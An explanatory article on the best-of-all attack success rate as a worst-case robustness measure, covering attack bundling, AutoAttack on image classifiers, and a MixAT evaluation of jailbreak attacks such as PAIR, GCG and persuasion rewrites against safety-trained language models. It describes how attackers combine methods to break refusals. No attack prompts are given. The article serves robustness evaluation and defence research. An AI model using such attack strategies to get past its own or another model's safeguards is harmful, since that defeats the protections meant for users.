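# Best-of-all attack success rate as a worst-case measure of a defence

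## What the measure counts and what it bounds

Researchers use the best-of-all attack success rate to test how well an AI model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. A tester runs several attacks on a defended model, using the same list of test items for each, and calculates the share of items on which at least one attack worked. This rate is a lower bound on the share of items that some attack would break if the attacker searched hard enough, which cannot usually be computed.

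The measure goes by several names. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, described it for image classifiers as the error rate under "attack bundling". *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training language models to resist attack, calls it the At Least One attack success rate. "Union coverage" is another name for the same count.

### The parts of a test

A *behaviour* is one test item. For a language model, it is a harmful request that the model should refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing website. For an image classifier, it is a picture that the model should label correctly.

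An *attack* is a procedure that alters the input so that the model fails on a given behaviour. On pictures, it usually changes pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. On language models, it may rephrase the request or append a string of characters to it. Sending the request unaltered is the trivial attack, which has its own column in the *MIXAT* results. Image researchers include the trivial attack in their definitions. For example, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) counts a picture towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly when unaltered and keeps that label under every permitted change.

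The *judge* decides whether an attempt succeeded. With pictures this is easy, since the tester compares two labels. With language models the judge, which may be a person, a string-matching rule or another model, reads a response and returns 1 or 0. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the usual term for the result, *attack success rate* (ASR), is misleading, because the rate is the share of goals reached (here, behaviours broken), not the share of attacks that succeed.

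Finally, the *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Knowledge can range from complete access to the model's parameters ("white-box") to none ("black-box"). For images, the limit on capability is often a maximum distance between the altered image and the original. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who is allowed to rewrite the model's weights can break any defence.

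### Three summaries of one table

The results form a *success matrix*, with a row for each behaviour $b$ and a column for each attack $a$. The entry $s(b,a)$ is $1$ if attack $a$ breaks behaviour $b$, and $0$ otherwise. Here is a made-up case with ten behaviours and a suite of three attacks.

| Behaviour | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
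| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share broken | 40% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The table supports three headline figures:

- The mean over attacks, $\operatorname{mean}_a \operatorname{mean}_b s(b,a)$, is (40 + 30 + 10) / 3 = 26.7%.
- The strongest-single-attack rate, $\max_a \operatorname{mean}_b s(b,a)$, is 40%, from attack A.
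- The best-of-all ASR, $\operatorname{mean}_b \max_a s(b,a)$, is 60%.

The mean describes an attacker who picks an attack at random. Goodfellow objects that attackers pick what works, and that a long row of low numbers makes a defence look strong. If the tester adds an attack D that never succeeds, the mean also drops from 26.7% to 20%, and the defence appears to have improved. The other two figures do not change.

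### The chain of inequalities

Let $A$ be the suite that the tester ran and $T$ the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, including the ones nobody has invented yet. The worst-case ASR is $\operatorname{mean}_b \max_{a\in T} s(b,a)$. Carlini and colleagues give a more general version, the expected value of the largest loss that any permitted input can cause. With a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the two agree on the tested behaviours. Then

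$$\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\operatorname{mean}_b s \;\le\; \max_{a\in A}\operatorname{mean}_b s \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_b\max_{a\in A} s \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_b\max_{a\in T} s .$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the mean over attacks is at most the strongest single rate.
2. Fix any attack $a^*$ in the suite. On every behaviour, $s(b,a^*) \le \max_a s(b,a)$. Averaging over behaviours shows that the ASR of $a^*$ is at most the best-of-all ASR. This holds for every choice of $a^*$, so it holds for the strongest.
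3. Every attack in $A$ is also in $T$, so on each behaviour the maximum over $T$ is at least the maximum over $A$. Average again.

The second inequality becomes an equality when one attack breaks every behaviour that any of the others breaks. The third becomes an equality when the suite contains, for each breakable behaviour, at least one attack that breaks it; no single attack has to be the best on every behaviour. Goodfellow states the same condition for his bundled rate, and contrasts it with the strongest-single-attack rate, which reaches the true value only if one algorithm is optimal on every example.

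The best-of-all ASR also cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger), because a maximum of zeros and ones cannot exceed their sum. In the example the sum is 80%, which is 20 points above the best-of-all ASR because it counts behaviours 3 and 4 twice, once for A and once for B. A reader who has only the separate rates of 40%, 30% and 10% therefore knows that the best-of-all ASR lies between 40% and 80%, but needs the per-behaviour results to narrow that range.

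### What independence would predict

One way to pick a point in that range is to suppose that the attacks succeed independently: knowing that A broke a behaviour tells you nothing about whether B did. The chance that every attack fails is then a product, and the expected best-of-all ASR is

$$1-\prod_{a\in A}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}_a\bigr).$$

For the example this gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 62.2%, which is close to the 60% in the table only because two deviations from independence nearly cancel. A and B both succeed on two behaviours, more than the 1.2 expected under independence, while C succeeds on none that A or B does, which is fewer than expected.

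For two attacks with rates $p$ and $q$ the correction is exact and short. Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between their two columns of zeros and ones. The best-of-all ASR is then

$$1-(1-p)(1-q)-\varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)} .$$

With only A and B in the suite, the correlation $\varphi$ is about 0.36, which lowers the predicted success rate from 58% to the true 50%. One would guess that correlation is generally positive, since some requests are presumably easier to get past a model, and every attack succeeds on the easy ones.

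A low $\varphi$ can partly reflect a gap between the two attacks' success rates, though. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which compares a genetic search with an attack driven by a language model, reports values from 0.114 to 0.213 for most of the safeguards tested and warns that such a gap holds $\varphi$ down. For the pair of rates it mentions, 0.22 and 0.74, $\varphi$ cannot go above roughly 0.31 even if the stronger attack breaks everything that the weaker one breaks. On one safeguard, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded in 225 of 300 attempts and the other attack in 22, with 20 successes in common. Counting either success gives 227 of 300, or 75.7%, compared with 76.8% expected under independence and 75% for the genetic search alone. The genetic search also had a far larger budget (a median of 720 candidate evaluations per behaviour against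 24), so the difference in success rates may have little to do with the kind of attack.

### Adding an attack

Adding an attack can never lower the best-of-all ASR, because a maximum over a larger set is never smaller. The increase equals the share of behaviours that only the new attack breaks. Suppose a fourth attack breaks behaviours 2, 5 and 7. Its own ASR is 30%, but earlier attacks had already broken 2 and 5, so the best-of-all ASR rises only from 60% to 70%. A near-copy of attack A would add almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues warn against padding a suite with near-copies, and give as an example two well-known image attacks that differ only in their initial random step.

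Best-of-all rates are hard to compare when they come from different numbers of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such figures generally grow with the number of options the attacker has. If one laboratory reports 60% from three attacks and another reports 70% from twelve, the difference may come entirely from the nine extra attacks. A developer who drops an attack from the suite can make the defence look better but never worse.

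### Which way the bound runs

The best-of-all ASR is a lower bound on worst-case attack success. Robustness is one minus the worst-case ASR, so subtracting from one turns the inequality round:

$$\text{robustness} \;\le\; 1-\text{best-of-all ASR}.$$

In the example, robustness is at most 40% and may be zero, because behaviours 7 to 10 survived A, B and C but might not survive another attack. Goodfellow explains that a successful attack on a test item shows that the model can be fooled there, but when an attack fails, some other attack might still succeed. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes the same point about image models, where accuracy under a fixed set of attacks guarantees nothing about attacks outside the set. A high surviving share may therefore come from a strong defence or from weak attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) observes that a fixed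 suite cannot distinguish between the two.

A lower bound on robustness needs a proof that no permitted change to the input makes an attack succeed, which researchers call certification. Checking this exactly is intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles!* notes for images, but some methods can certify part of a test set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Comparing them also checks the proof, since a successful attack on a certified image would show that the certificate was wrong. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a suite of four that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. The AutoAttack paper counts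 an image as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it and calls this "worst case evaluation", which is accurate only if it means the worst of those four attacks.

Some papers nevertheless use the phrase "lower bound of robustness". *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defines evaluation as the search for a defence's lower bound of robustness, and counts an evaluation as reliable when it gets close to that bound. The bound here is the true minimum accuracy, which attacks approach from above, so a lower measured accuracy is progress. This usage is mathematically correct, but the phrase is misleading when applied to the measured accuracy, because it makes that number sound like a guarantee.

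A second source of confusion is that the same number can be an upper bound on one quantity and a lower bound on another. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that robustness measured with strong white-box attacks is an upper bound on worst-case robustness and a conservative lower bound on robustness against attackers who know less. The lower bound holds only if less informed attackers do no better. This is true for the best possible white-box attack, because a fully informed attacker can ignore the extra information, but it can be false for the white-box attacks an evaluation actually used. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that spoil the gradients (which attacks use to find small changes to the input that will help), so that attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.

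### Two conditions

The last step of the proof assumes that every attack in the suite lies within the threat model. If C uses something the threat model forbids, its success on behaviour 6 does not count, and the valid figure is 50%. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance. An attack that stays within a limit on each pixel but exceeds that distance may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not break the defence, because the claim does not cover it.

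The chain also assumes that every 1 in the matrix is a real success. If the judge misread the response to C on behaviour 6, the figure is again 10 points too high. It can then exceed the worst-case ASR, in which case it is no longer a lower bound. Missing a real success is less harmful, because recording a 0 instead of a 1 makes the lower bound looser but leaves it valid.

Both conditions concern only the listed behaviours. Extending the result to harmful requests in general depends on how well a list of ten or forty items represents the rest.

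### Two attackers

Best-of-all ASR takes the maximum over attacks for each behaviour and then averages over behaviours, so it corresponds to an attacker who can use whichever attack works on each behaviour. The strongest-single-attack rate averages each attack's results over behaviours and then takes the maximum, which corresponds to an attacker who must use the same attack on every behaviour. In the example, the first attacker succeeds on six behaviours and the second on four.

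Chouldechova and colleagues call these settings "goal-specific" and "universal". They generally use "Top" for figures with the maximum inside the average, such as the best-of-all ASR, and "Best" for figures with the maximum outside it. They also found that published papers use the terms inconsistently: one large comparison of attacks on language models uses "Top-1" for the goal-specific figure, while another paper uses it for the universal one. A single attack can also be more or less universal. A fixed template that accepts any request is universal in the full sense, while a procedure that computes a fresh suffix for every request is a single column in the matrix but already adapts to the behaviour. Even the strongest-single-attack rate may therefore describe an opponent with a good deal of freedom to tailor its prompts.

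Some threat models force the attacker to commit to a single attack against all test items. In data poisoning, for example, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model sees any test item. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives a case with two test samples, in which the attacker can tamper with enough data to flip either prediction but not both at once. When each sample is assessed separately, neither is safe, so certified robustness is 0%. But a single set of tampered data can make only one of them fail, so accuracy stays at 50% when they are assessed together.

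The per-behaviour order is the natural one for an attacker who wants a chatbot to answer one particular harmful request, since that attacker doesn't care whether the same attack works on other requests. But the attacker still has to find an attack that works, and Goodfellow lists circumstances that make this harder: the service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting, the model may answer at random so that an input that worked once fails the next time, or the attacker may learn the starting input too late to try much. An attacker with a private copy of the model avoids the ban by testing attacks on the copy and sending only the one that succeeds. These obstacles don't affect the bound, because worst-case ASR counts a behaviour as broken if a permitted attack exists, whether or not anybody has time to find it.

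## Image classifiers: from attack bundling to AutoAttack

Choosing the strongest attack for each target separately is an old practice in computer security, and Goodfellow says he does not know who started it. In research on image classifiers, he credits Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who described the idea briefly in 2018. He and two co-authors named it "attack bundling" the same year. In a later report of his own, he added the technique to CleverHans, a software library for testing classifiers against attack, and argued that researchers should stop relying on two common kinds of results table.

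### Three ways to report the same attacks

What Goodfellow calls a "many attack table" lists only a separate error rate for each attack. In his made-up example, the model errs on 1% of images with no attack, 3% under the first attack, 11% under the second and 99% under the third. Goodfellow rejects such tables as evidence that a defence is strong, but finds them useful for diagnosis. If a model resists attacks that follow its gradients but fails on images altered using a different model, its gradients are probably misleading, a fault known as gradient masking.

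A "worst attack table" adds a column with the highest rate, here 99%, which is the strongest-single-attack rate. This rate is enough to show that a defence is broken, but Goodfellow argues that it cannot show that a defence works, because it can be almost 100 percentage points below the true error rate. Suppose there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and attack $i$ fools the model only on image $i$. Every attack then has an error rate of $1/n$, so the worst-attack column also shows $1/n$, but the bundled rate is 100% because each image has an attack that succeeds on it. With a thousand images, the worst-attack column would show 0.1%.

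This is as bad as the underestimate can get for a given number of attacks. The best-of-all ASR cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, and none of those is higher than the strongest. For $k$ attacks whose strongest rate is $p$,

$$p \;\le\; \text{best-of-all ASR} \;\le\; \min(1,\,kp).$$

Goodfellow's construction reaches the upper limit, with $k=n$ and $p=1/n$. A suite of four attacks could hide at most 75 percentage points, and only if each attack broke a different quarter of the images.

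Goodfellow's own experiment found a much smaller effect. He attacked a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. He used two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that makes the model's answer worse and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. One version took 40 steps and the other took 1,000 smaller ones. Bundling both with random noise gave an attack "just slightly stronger" than the 1,000-step version alone. Restarting each attack from several random points and keeping the best result for each image strengthened the attack further.

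Goodfellow shows these results as curves for a single model and doesn't put a number on the gaps. Both attacks are also versions of PGD, so the small gain is weak evidence about bundling attacks of different kinds. The gain from restarts is easier to interpret because, as he points out, $n$ random restarts can count as a bundle of $n$ attacks. A tester who runs one attack with ten restarts has already taken a maximum over ten columns, even if the paper lists it as a single attack.

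### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow among them, made per-example reporting an item on their checklist for papers that propose defences. They ask for

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\; f(a(x)),$$

where $x$ runs over the images and $a$ over the attacks. If $f$ is 1 when the model still labels the altered image correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the minimum drops to 0 as soon as one attack succeeds. The average is then the *robust accuracy* under the suite. If the suite includes the trivial attack of leaving the image alone, this is one minus the best-of-all ASR, so a lower robust accuracy means a more successful suite.

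Carlini and colleagues call the per-example figure "strictly more useful", but note that the rate for the most damaging single attack is often very close to it in practice. They also prefer the per-example figure because it makes defences easier to compare. If one defence does better against attack X and another does better against attack Y, the separate rates don't show which defence is stronger, especially when X is a weak attack. Taking the optimum over all attacks on each image gives one number per defence. The comparison still needs a shared threat model, and each number is only a bound, so the ranking could change if a later attack hurts one defence more than the other.

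The per-image results can also reveal a faulty attack. An attack that uses the model's gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should rarely fail on an image where a gradient-free attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to look for such images and find out what went wrong, because the averages can look normal despite them.

### The freedom to try everything first

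Account bans, starting images that arrive late and randomised defences can stop an attacker from trying every attack in advance. Goodfellow considers how much of this ability the attacker can recover.

An attacker who can send inputs to the model and see its outputs can try the whole bundle. An attacker without that access can test the candidates on a collection of other models and send the one that fools the most of them, hoping it also fools the target. This choice is partly a guess, so the attacker will sometimes send the wrong candidate and succeed less often than the best-of-all ASR indicates. For a randomised defence, Goodfellow proposes calling the model $m$ times on each candidate and choosing the one with the best average.

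Goodfellow offers no solution for cases where the attacker is short of time. If an attacker can run only one or two attacks, the success rate of the strongest single attack is probably a better forecast of the attacker's success than the best-of-all ASR. Goodfellow also sees no clear method for evaluating defences in the black-box setting. He repeats the advice of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner to test mainly in the white-box setting, where an attacker can usually rehearse without penalty.

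### AutoAttack's four attacks

A tester who bundles attacks still has to choose which ones to include. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with poor evaluations. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence, and the habit of relying on PGD or weaker versions of it. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks with no settings for the user to choose.

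Two of its attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. The first is designed to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a model is extremely confident, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient of this loss to zero, so the gradient no longer shows how to change the image. Croce and Hein show this on one published defence by dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

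The second attack uses a loss that such rescaling cannot affect. It divides the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The version in AutoAttack targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD accepts any such change within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries to the model for each image.

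Croce and Hein combined such different attacks for two reasons. On some classifiers, one attack fails badly while another works well. Attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images, so counting every image that at least one attack breaks can give a higher total than any single attack.

### What AutoAttack found

The AutoAttack evaluation covered 49 models without random components from recent papers. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception had a reported robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The original evaluation of that model had used an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation.

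The results also show how much the per-image maximum adds. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of one model from each of four papers: Carmon et al., Wang and Zhang, Pang et al., and Xiao et al. All four models classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square | All four attacks | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
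| Carmon | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For Carmon's model, the strongest single attack leaves 59.54% robust accuracy and the whole suite leaves 59.53%. Over the 49 models, the median difference between the suite and the strongest attack on each model is about 0.02 points. The difference exceeds one point for only five models and is largest for Wang and Zhang's, at 2.17 points. Carlini and colleagues' remark about the worst single attack therefore holds for nearly all of these defences, and none of them behaves like Goodfellow's construction with $n$ attacks.

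But the strongest attack varies between models. On Pang's model, PGD with cross-entropy leaves 89.48% accuracy, while PGD with the rescaled loss leaves 0%. On Xiao's model, FAB never succeeds, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. PGD with the rescaled loss was the most dependable, always within 12 points of the best attack. A tester who ran all four attacks and reported only the strongest would usually overestimate worst-case accuracy by a few hundredths of a point, whereas one who picked a single attack in advance could be wrong by almost 90 points. Most of the benefit came from having several different attacks to choose from, and little from choosing separately for each image.

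For one of the models, a classifier of handwritten digits, AutoAttack came within 0.64 percentage points of the true worst case. The model's developers had trained it so that they could prove a minimum robust accuracy, and they proved that it was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences with random components. For each image, they counted the attack that did best on average over five runs, much as Goodfellow had suggested. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. Choosing the attack separately for each image made more difference for these defences. In one test, it lowered accuracy from 30.1% under the strongest attack to 26.3%. Some of that drop may be luck, if the same five runs served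 both to choose the attack and to score it.

### Skipping the images that have already fallen

Once one attack has broken an image, the others cannot change that image's contribution to the best-of-all ASR. Goodfellow therefore says that an attacker who wants the highest error rate should stop attacking an image as soon as one attack succeeds. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) apply this rule to AutoAttack by running its four attacks in a fixed order and giving each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

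In the ten-behaviour example from the first section, attack A runs on all ten behaviours and breaks four. B then runs on the remaining six and breaks one, and C runs on the remaining five and breaks one. This takes 21 runs instead of the full matrix's 30, and the best-of-all success rate is 60% either way. Changing the order changes the number of runs (C, then B, then A takes 25) but not the success rate, provided that each attack gives the same result on a behaviour whenever it runs.

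Running the attacks in sequence saves much of the computation on weak defences but little on strong ones. On Carmon's model most images survive, so it avoids only about a quarter of the runs. On Pang's model no images survive the second attack, so the last two are not needed.

The sequential run leaves the success matrix incomplete. B gets credit for one behaviour, although it would have broken three if it had gone first. A tester can't recover B's own ASR from such a run or measure how much the attacks overlap. To publish the separate columns in the table above, Croce and Hein needed results for each attack on all the images.

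The Composite Adversarial Attack, which Mao and colleagues published in 2021, runs attacks in a chain, starting each one from the image altered by the previous one. The changes accumulate, so the method trims them when they exceed the permitted size. The chain produces one final image, so it belongs in the success matrix as a single column.

### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard made AutoAttack the standard test for image defences. The leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations by the time its paper was revised, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. For CIFAR-10, the main threat model allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. A second leaderboard limits the Euclidean size of the whole change to 0.5. Croce and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, which Carlini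 had criticised for averaging over attacks instead of reporting the worst case.

The leaderboard's maintainers accept only models on which they expect the four-attack suite to work. A model must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The maintainers exclude other defences because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without being much more robust, and because no standard test works reliably on them. The restrictions make the entries comparable, but a close bound for a model on the leaderboard is little evidence of how well the same attacks would do on an excluded defence.

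The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, since an adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defence) may lower accuracy further than the fixed suite does. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries shown in the paper, outside evaluations lowered the figure by 0.01 to 0.06 points. The column appears to record the lowest result from any single evaluation. If so, it resembles Goodfellow's worst-attack table, and combining the evaluations image by image might lower the figure further.

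AutoAttack's error was much larger for Xiao's model. Square Attack had reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, which is the warning sign that Carlini and colleagues describe. When Croce and colleagues reran the suite's Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had claimed 52.4%, so AutoAttack had exposed most of the overestimate, but its figure was still more than twice the new one.

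After this case, they made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. When they wrote, Xiao's model was the only one on the leaderboard that had triggered the warning. The warning requires a record of which attack broke which image, which the final percentage doesn't include.

### Choosing the suite by algorithm

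Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement, whereas *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses an algorithm, AutoAE, to choose them. AutoAE starts with an empty suite and a pool of candidate attacks, each of which can run for different numbers of steps. At every stage it adds the attack and step count that raise the best-of-all ASR most per extra step. It stops when no candidate would raise the ASR further, or when the next addition would exceed the total step limit.

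The ten-behaviour example shows how this differs from picking the attacks with the highest individual ASRs. Suppose A, B, C and the fourth attack, which breaks behaviours 2, 5 and 7, all cost the same. The algorithm first picks A, which breaks four behaviours. B and the fourth attack both have an ASR of 30%, but after A the fourth attack adds two behaviours (5 and 7) and B adds only one (5). The algorithm therefore picks the fourth attack next, and then C, which adds behaviour 6. It leaves out B, which now adds nothing, even though B's ASR is three times that of C.

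This step-by-step approach works because the best-of-all ASR has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Let $Q(S)$ be the best-of-all ASR of a suite $S$. For any larger suite $S'$ that contains $S$, and any attack $a$,

$$Q(S'\cup\{a\})-Q(S') \;\le\; Q(S\cup\{a\})-Q(S).$$

The proof goes through the behaviours one at a time. Attack $a$ adds a behaviour to the total only if it breaks that behaviour and no attack already in the suite does. Enlarging the suite can remove behaviours from the set that $a$ adds, but it can't put new ones in. In the example, the fourth attack adds 30 points to an empty suite, 20 after A, and 10 after A, B and C.

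Finding the best possible suite is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving it exactly in general. Diminishing returns nevertheless guarantee that AutoAE reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest best-of-all ASR available from the same pool with the same number of steps. This guarantee applies only to the model and images on which the algorithm built the suite, and it does not cover attacks missing from the pool.

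Whether the suite also works on other models therefore has to be tested. Liu, Peng and Tang used a single CIFAR-10 classifier for each of two threat models to build a suite that drew on AutoAttack's component attacks. They then applied the suites without further tuning to 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The measured robust accuracy was at least as low as under AutoAttack and the Composite Adversarial Attack in 44 cases, and lower than the best known figure in 29. Many leaderboard entries had therefore been at least slightly too high, including some that had already gone through outside evaluation.

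### From one permitted change to a curve

All these figures depend on the permitted size of the change, usually written $\varepsilon$. A defence may do well at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and fail just beyond it. *Adversarial Frontiers* replaces the single figure with a curve that gives robust accuracy at every size. Carlini and colleagues had recommended such curves, and Goodfellow had noted that bundling could produce them.

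The method uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. For image $x$, attack $a$ returns a distance $d_a(x)$. The suite keeps the smallest distance for each image,

$$d^*(x)=\min_a d_a(x),$$

and the robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d^*(x)>\varepsilon$. The smallest distance is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when at least one attack has found a change of that size or less. One minus the curve is therefore the best-of-all ASR at each $\varepsilon$. A single run of each attack supplies the whole curve, while an attack with a fixed limit needs a separate run for each new limit.

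Suppose attack A needs changes of 2, 6 and 9 to break three images, and attack B needs 5, 3 and 10. The smallest distances for the three images are 2, 3 and 9. With a limit of 4, each attack breaks one image and together they break two, so bundling doubles the success rate from 33% to 67%. With a limit of 6, both attacks break the same two images, so bundling adds nothing. A gain that is small at one limit, as most are in the AutoAttack results, may therefore not be small at another.

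*Adversarial Frontiers* calls the curve from the full pool of attacks the "attack frontier" and scores smaller suites by how close they come to it. Let $\rho(0)$ be the accuracy on unaltered images, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ the size at which the frontier reaches zero, and $S$ the area under a curve up to that size. The score is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_{\text{suite}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_{\text{frontier}}}.$$

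An attack that never succeeds has a flat curve and scores 0, and a suite that matches the frontier scores 1. The frontier is a best-of-all result, so a score of 1 means only that the suite is as good as the whole pool of attacks.

A greedy algorithm similar to AutoAE then divides a fixed number of queries among the attacks. At each stage, it gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per added query. Some attacks get only 100 to 200 queries out of a possible 1,000, because running them longer rarely produced a smaller change.

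The resulting suites compared well with AutoAttack on 13 defences that were not used to build them. When the limit was on the Euclidean size of the change, a suite with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. When the limit was on the sum of all pixel changes, the suites matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. With a limit on each pixel, the most common setting on RobustBench, they matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10, so AutoAttack still gave the tighter bound for at least three defences.

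AutoAttack's rankings also changed with the permitted perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places when the limit on Euclidean size differed from RobustBench's standard value. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places under the per-pixel limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes to rank defences by the area between each defence's robustness curve and the best robustness that any model in the comparison achieves at each size. This avoids choosing a single $\varepsilon$, but a defence's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison. The ranking can also favour a defence that does well at sizes a user's threat model rules out.

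## MixAT: ranking trained defences on forty behaviours

In the image tests, AutoAttack's best-of-all ASR was usually within a few hundredths of a point of that of its strongest single attack. The gap is much wider in *MIXAT*'s evaluation of language models.

The paper's defence, also called MixAT, is a form of adversarial training. During training, the developer attacks the model with altered requests and teaches it to refuse them. MixAT rephrases requests and shifts their embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model) in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. By default, about half the training batches combine both changes, and the rest only shift the embeddings of the original request.

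### The evaluation

The suite has six attacks, and a seventh column covers the unaltered request. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN revise a prompt over several rounds. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose a string to append, and Human Jailbreaks is a set of human-written prompts. A language model judges the responses.

The behaviours come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Its test set has 320 text items, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). *MIXAT* leaves out requests for copyrighted text, which small models often cannot reproduce, and uses the first 40 of the remaining 240.

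The four main models are Zephyr-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The defences compared with MixAT include R2D2, which trains on GCG strings; CAT, which shifts embeddings only; and LAT, which perturbs the model's inner layers and has KL and SFT versions. RPO and PAT put a fixed defensive text in front of the request instead of retraining the model. The comparison also includes three variants of MixAT: PAP-AT trains on rephrasings alone, DualAT uses rephrasings and shifted embeddings in separate batches, and MixAT + GCG adds some GCG strings to the training mix. Not every defence appears on every model, and the main table covers 27 defended models.

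### How much the other attacks add

The table below gives seven of the 27, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the seven separate rates using the independence formula from the first section.

| Defence | Model | Strongest single attack | Best-of-all | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 65.0 (PAP) | 77.5 | 87.0 |
| LAT SFT | Zephyr-7B | 30.0 (PAP, TAP) | 52.5 | 77.6 |
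| MixAT | Zephyr-7B | 12.5 (GCG) | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| LAT KL, released model | Llama3-8B | 25.0 (Human Jailbreaks) | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| MixAT | Llama3-8B | 22.5 (GCG) | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| MixAT + GCG | Llama3-8B | 7.5 (PAIR) | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| LAT KL | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.5 (PAIR) | 75.0 | 80.6 |

No single attack succeeds on more than 17 of the 40 behaviours against the Qwen model with LAT KL, but at least one attack succeeds on 30 of them. Across all 27 defended models, the median gap between the strongest single attack's success rate and the best-of-all rate is 12.5 percentage points.

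LAT KL on Qwen2.5-14B and LAT SFT on Zephyr-7B have almost the same average attack success rate over the seven columns, at 19.3% (54 successes) and 18.6% (52 successes). But the 54 successes fell on 30 different behaviours and the 52 on only 21, so the attacks overlapped much more on LAT SFT.

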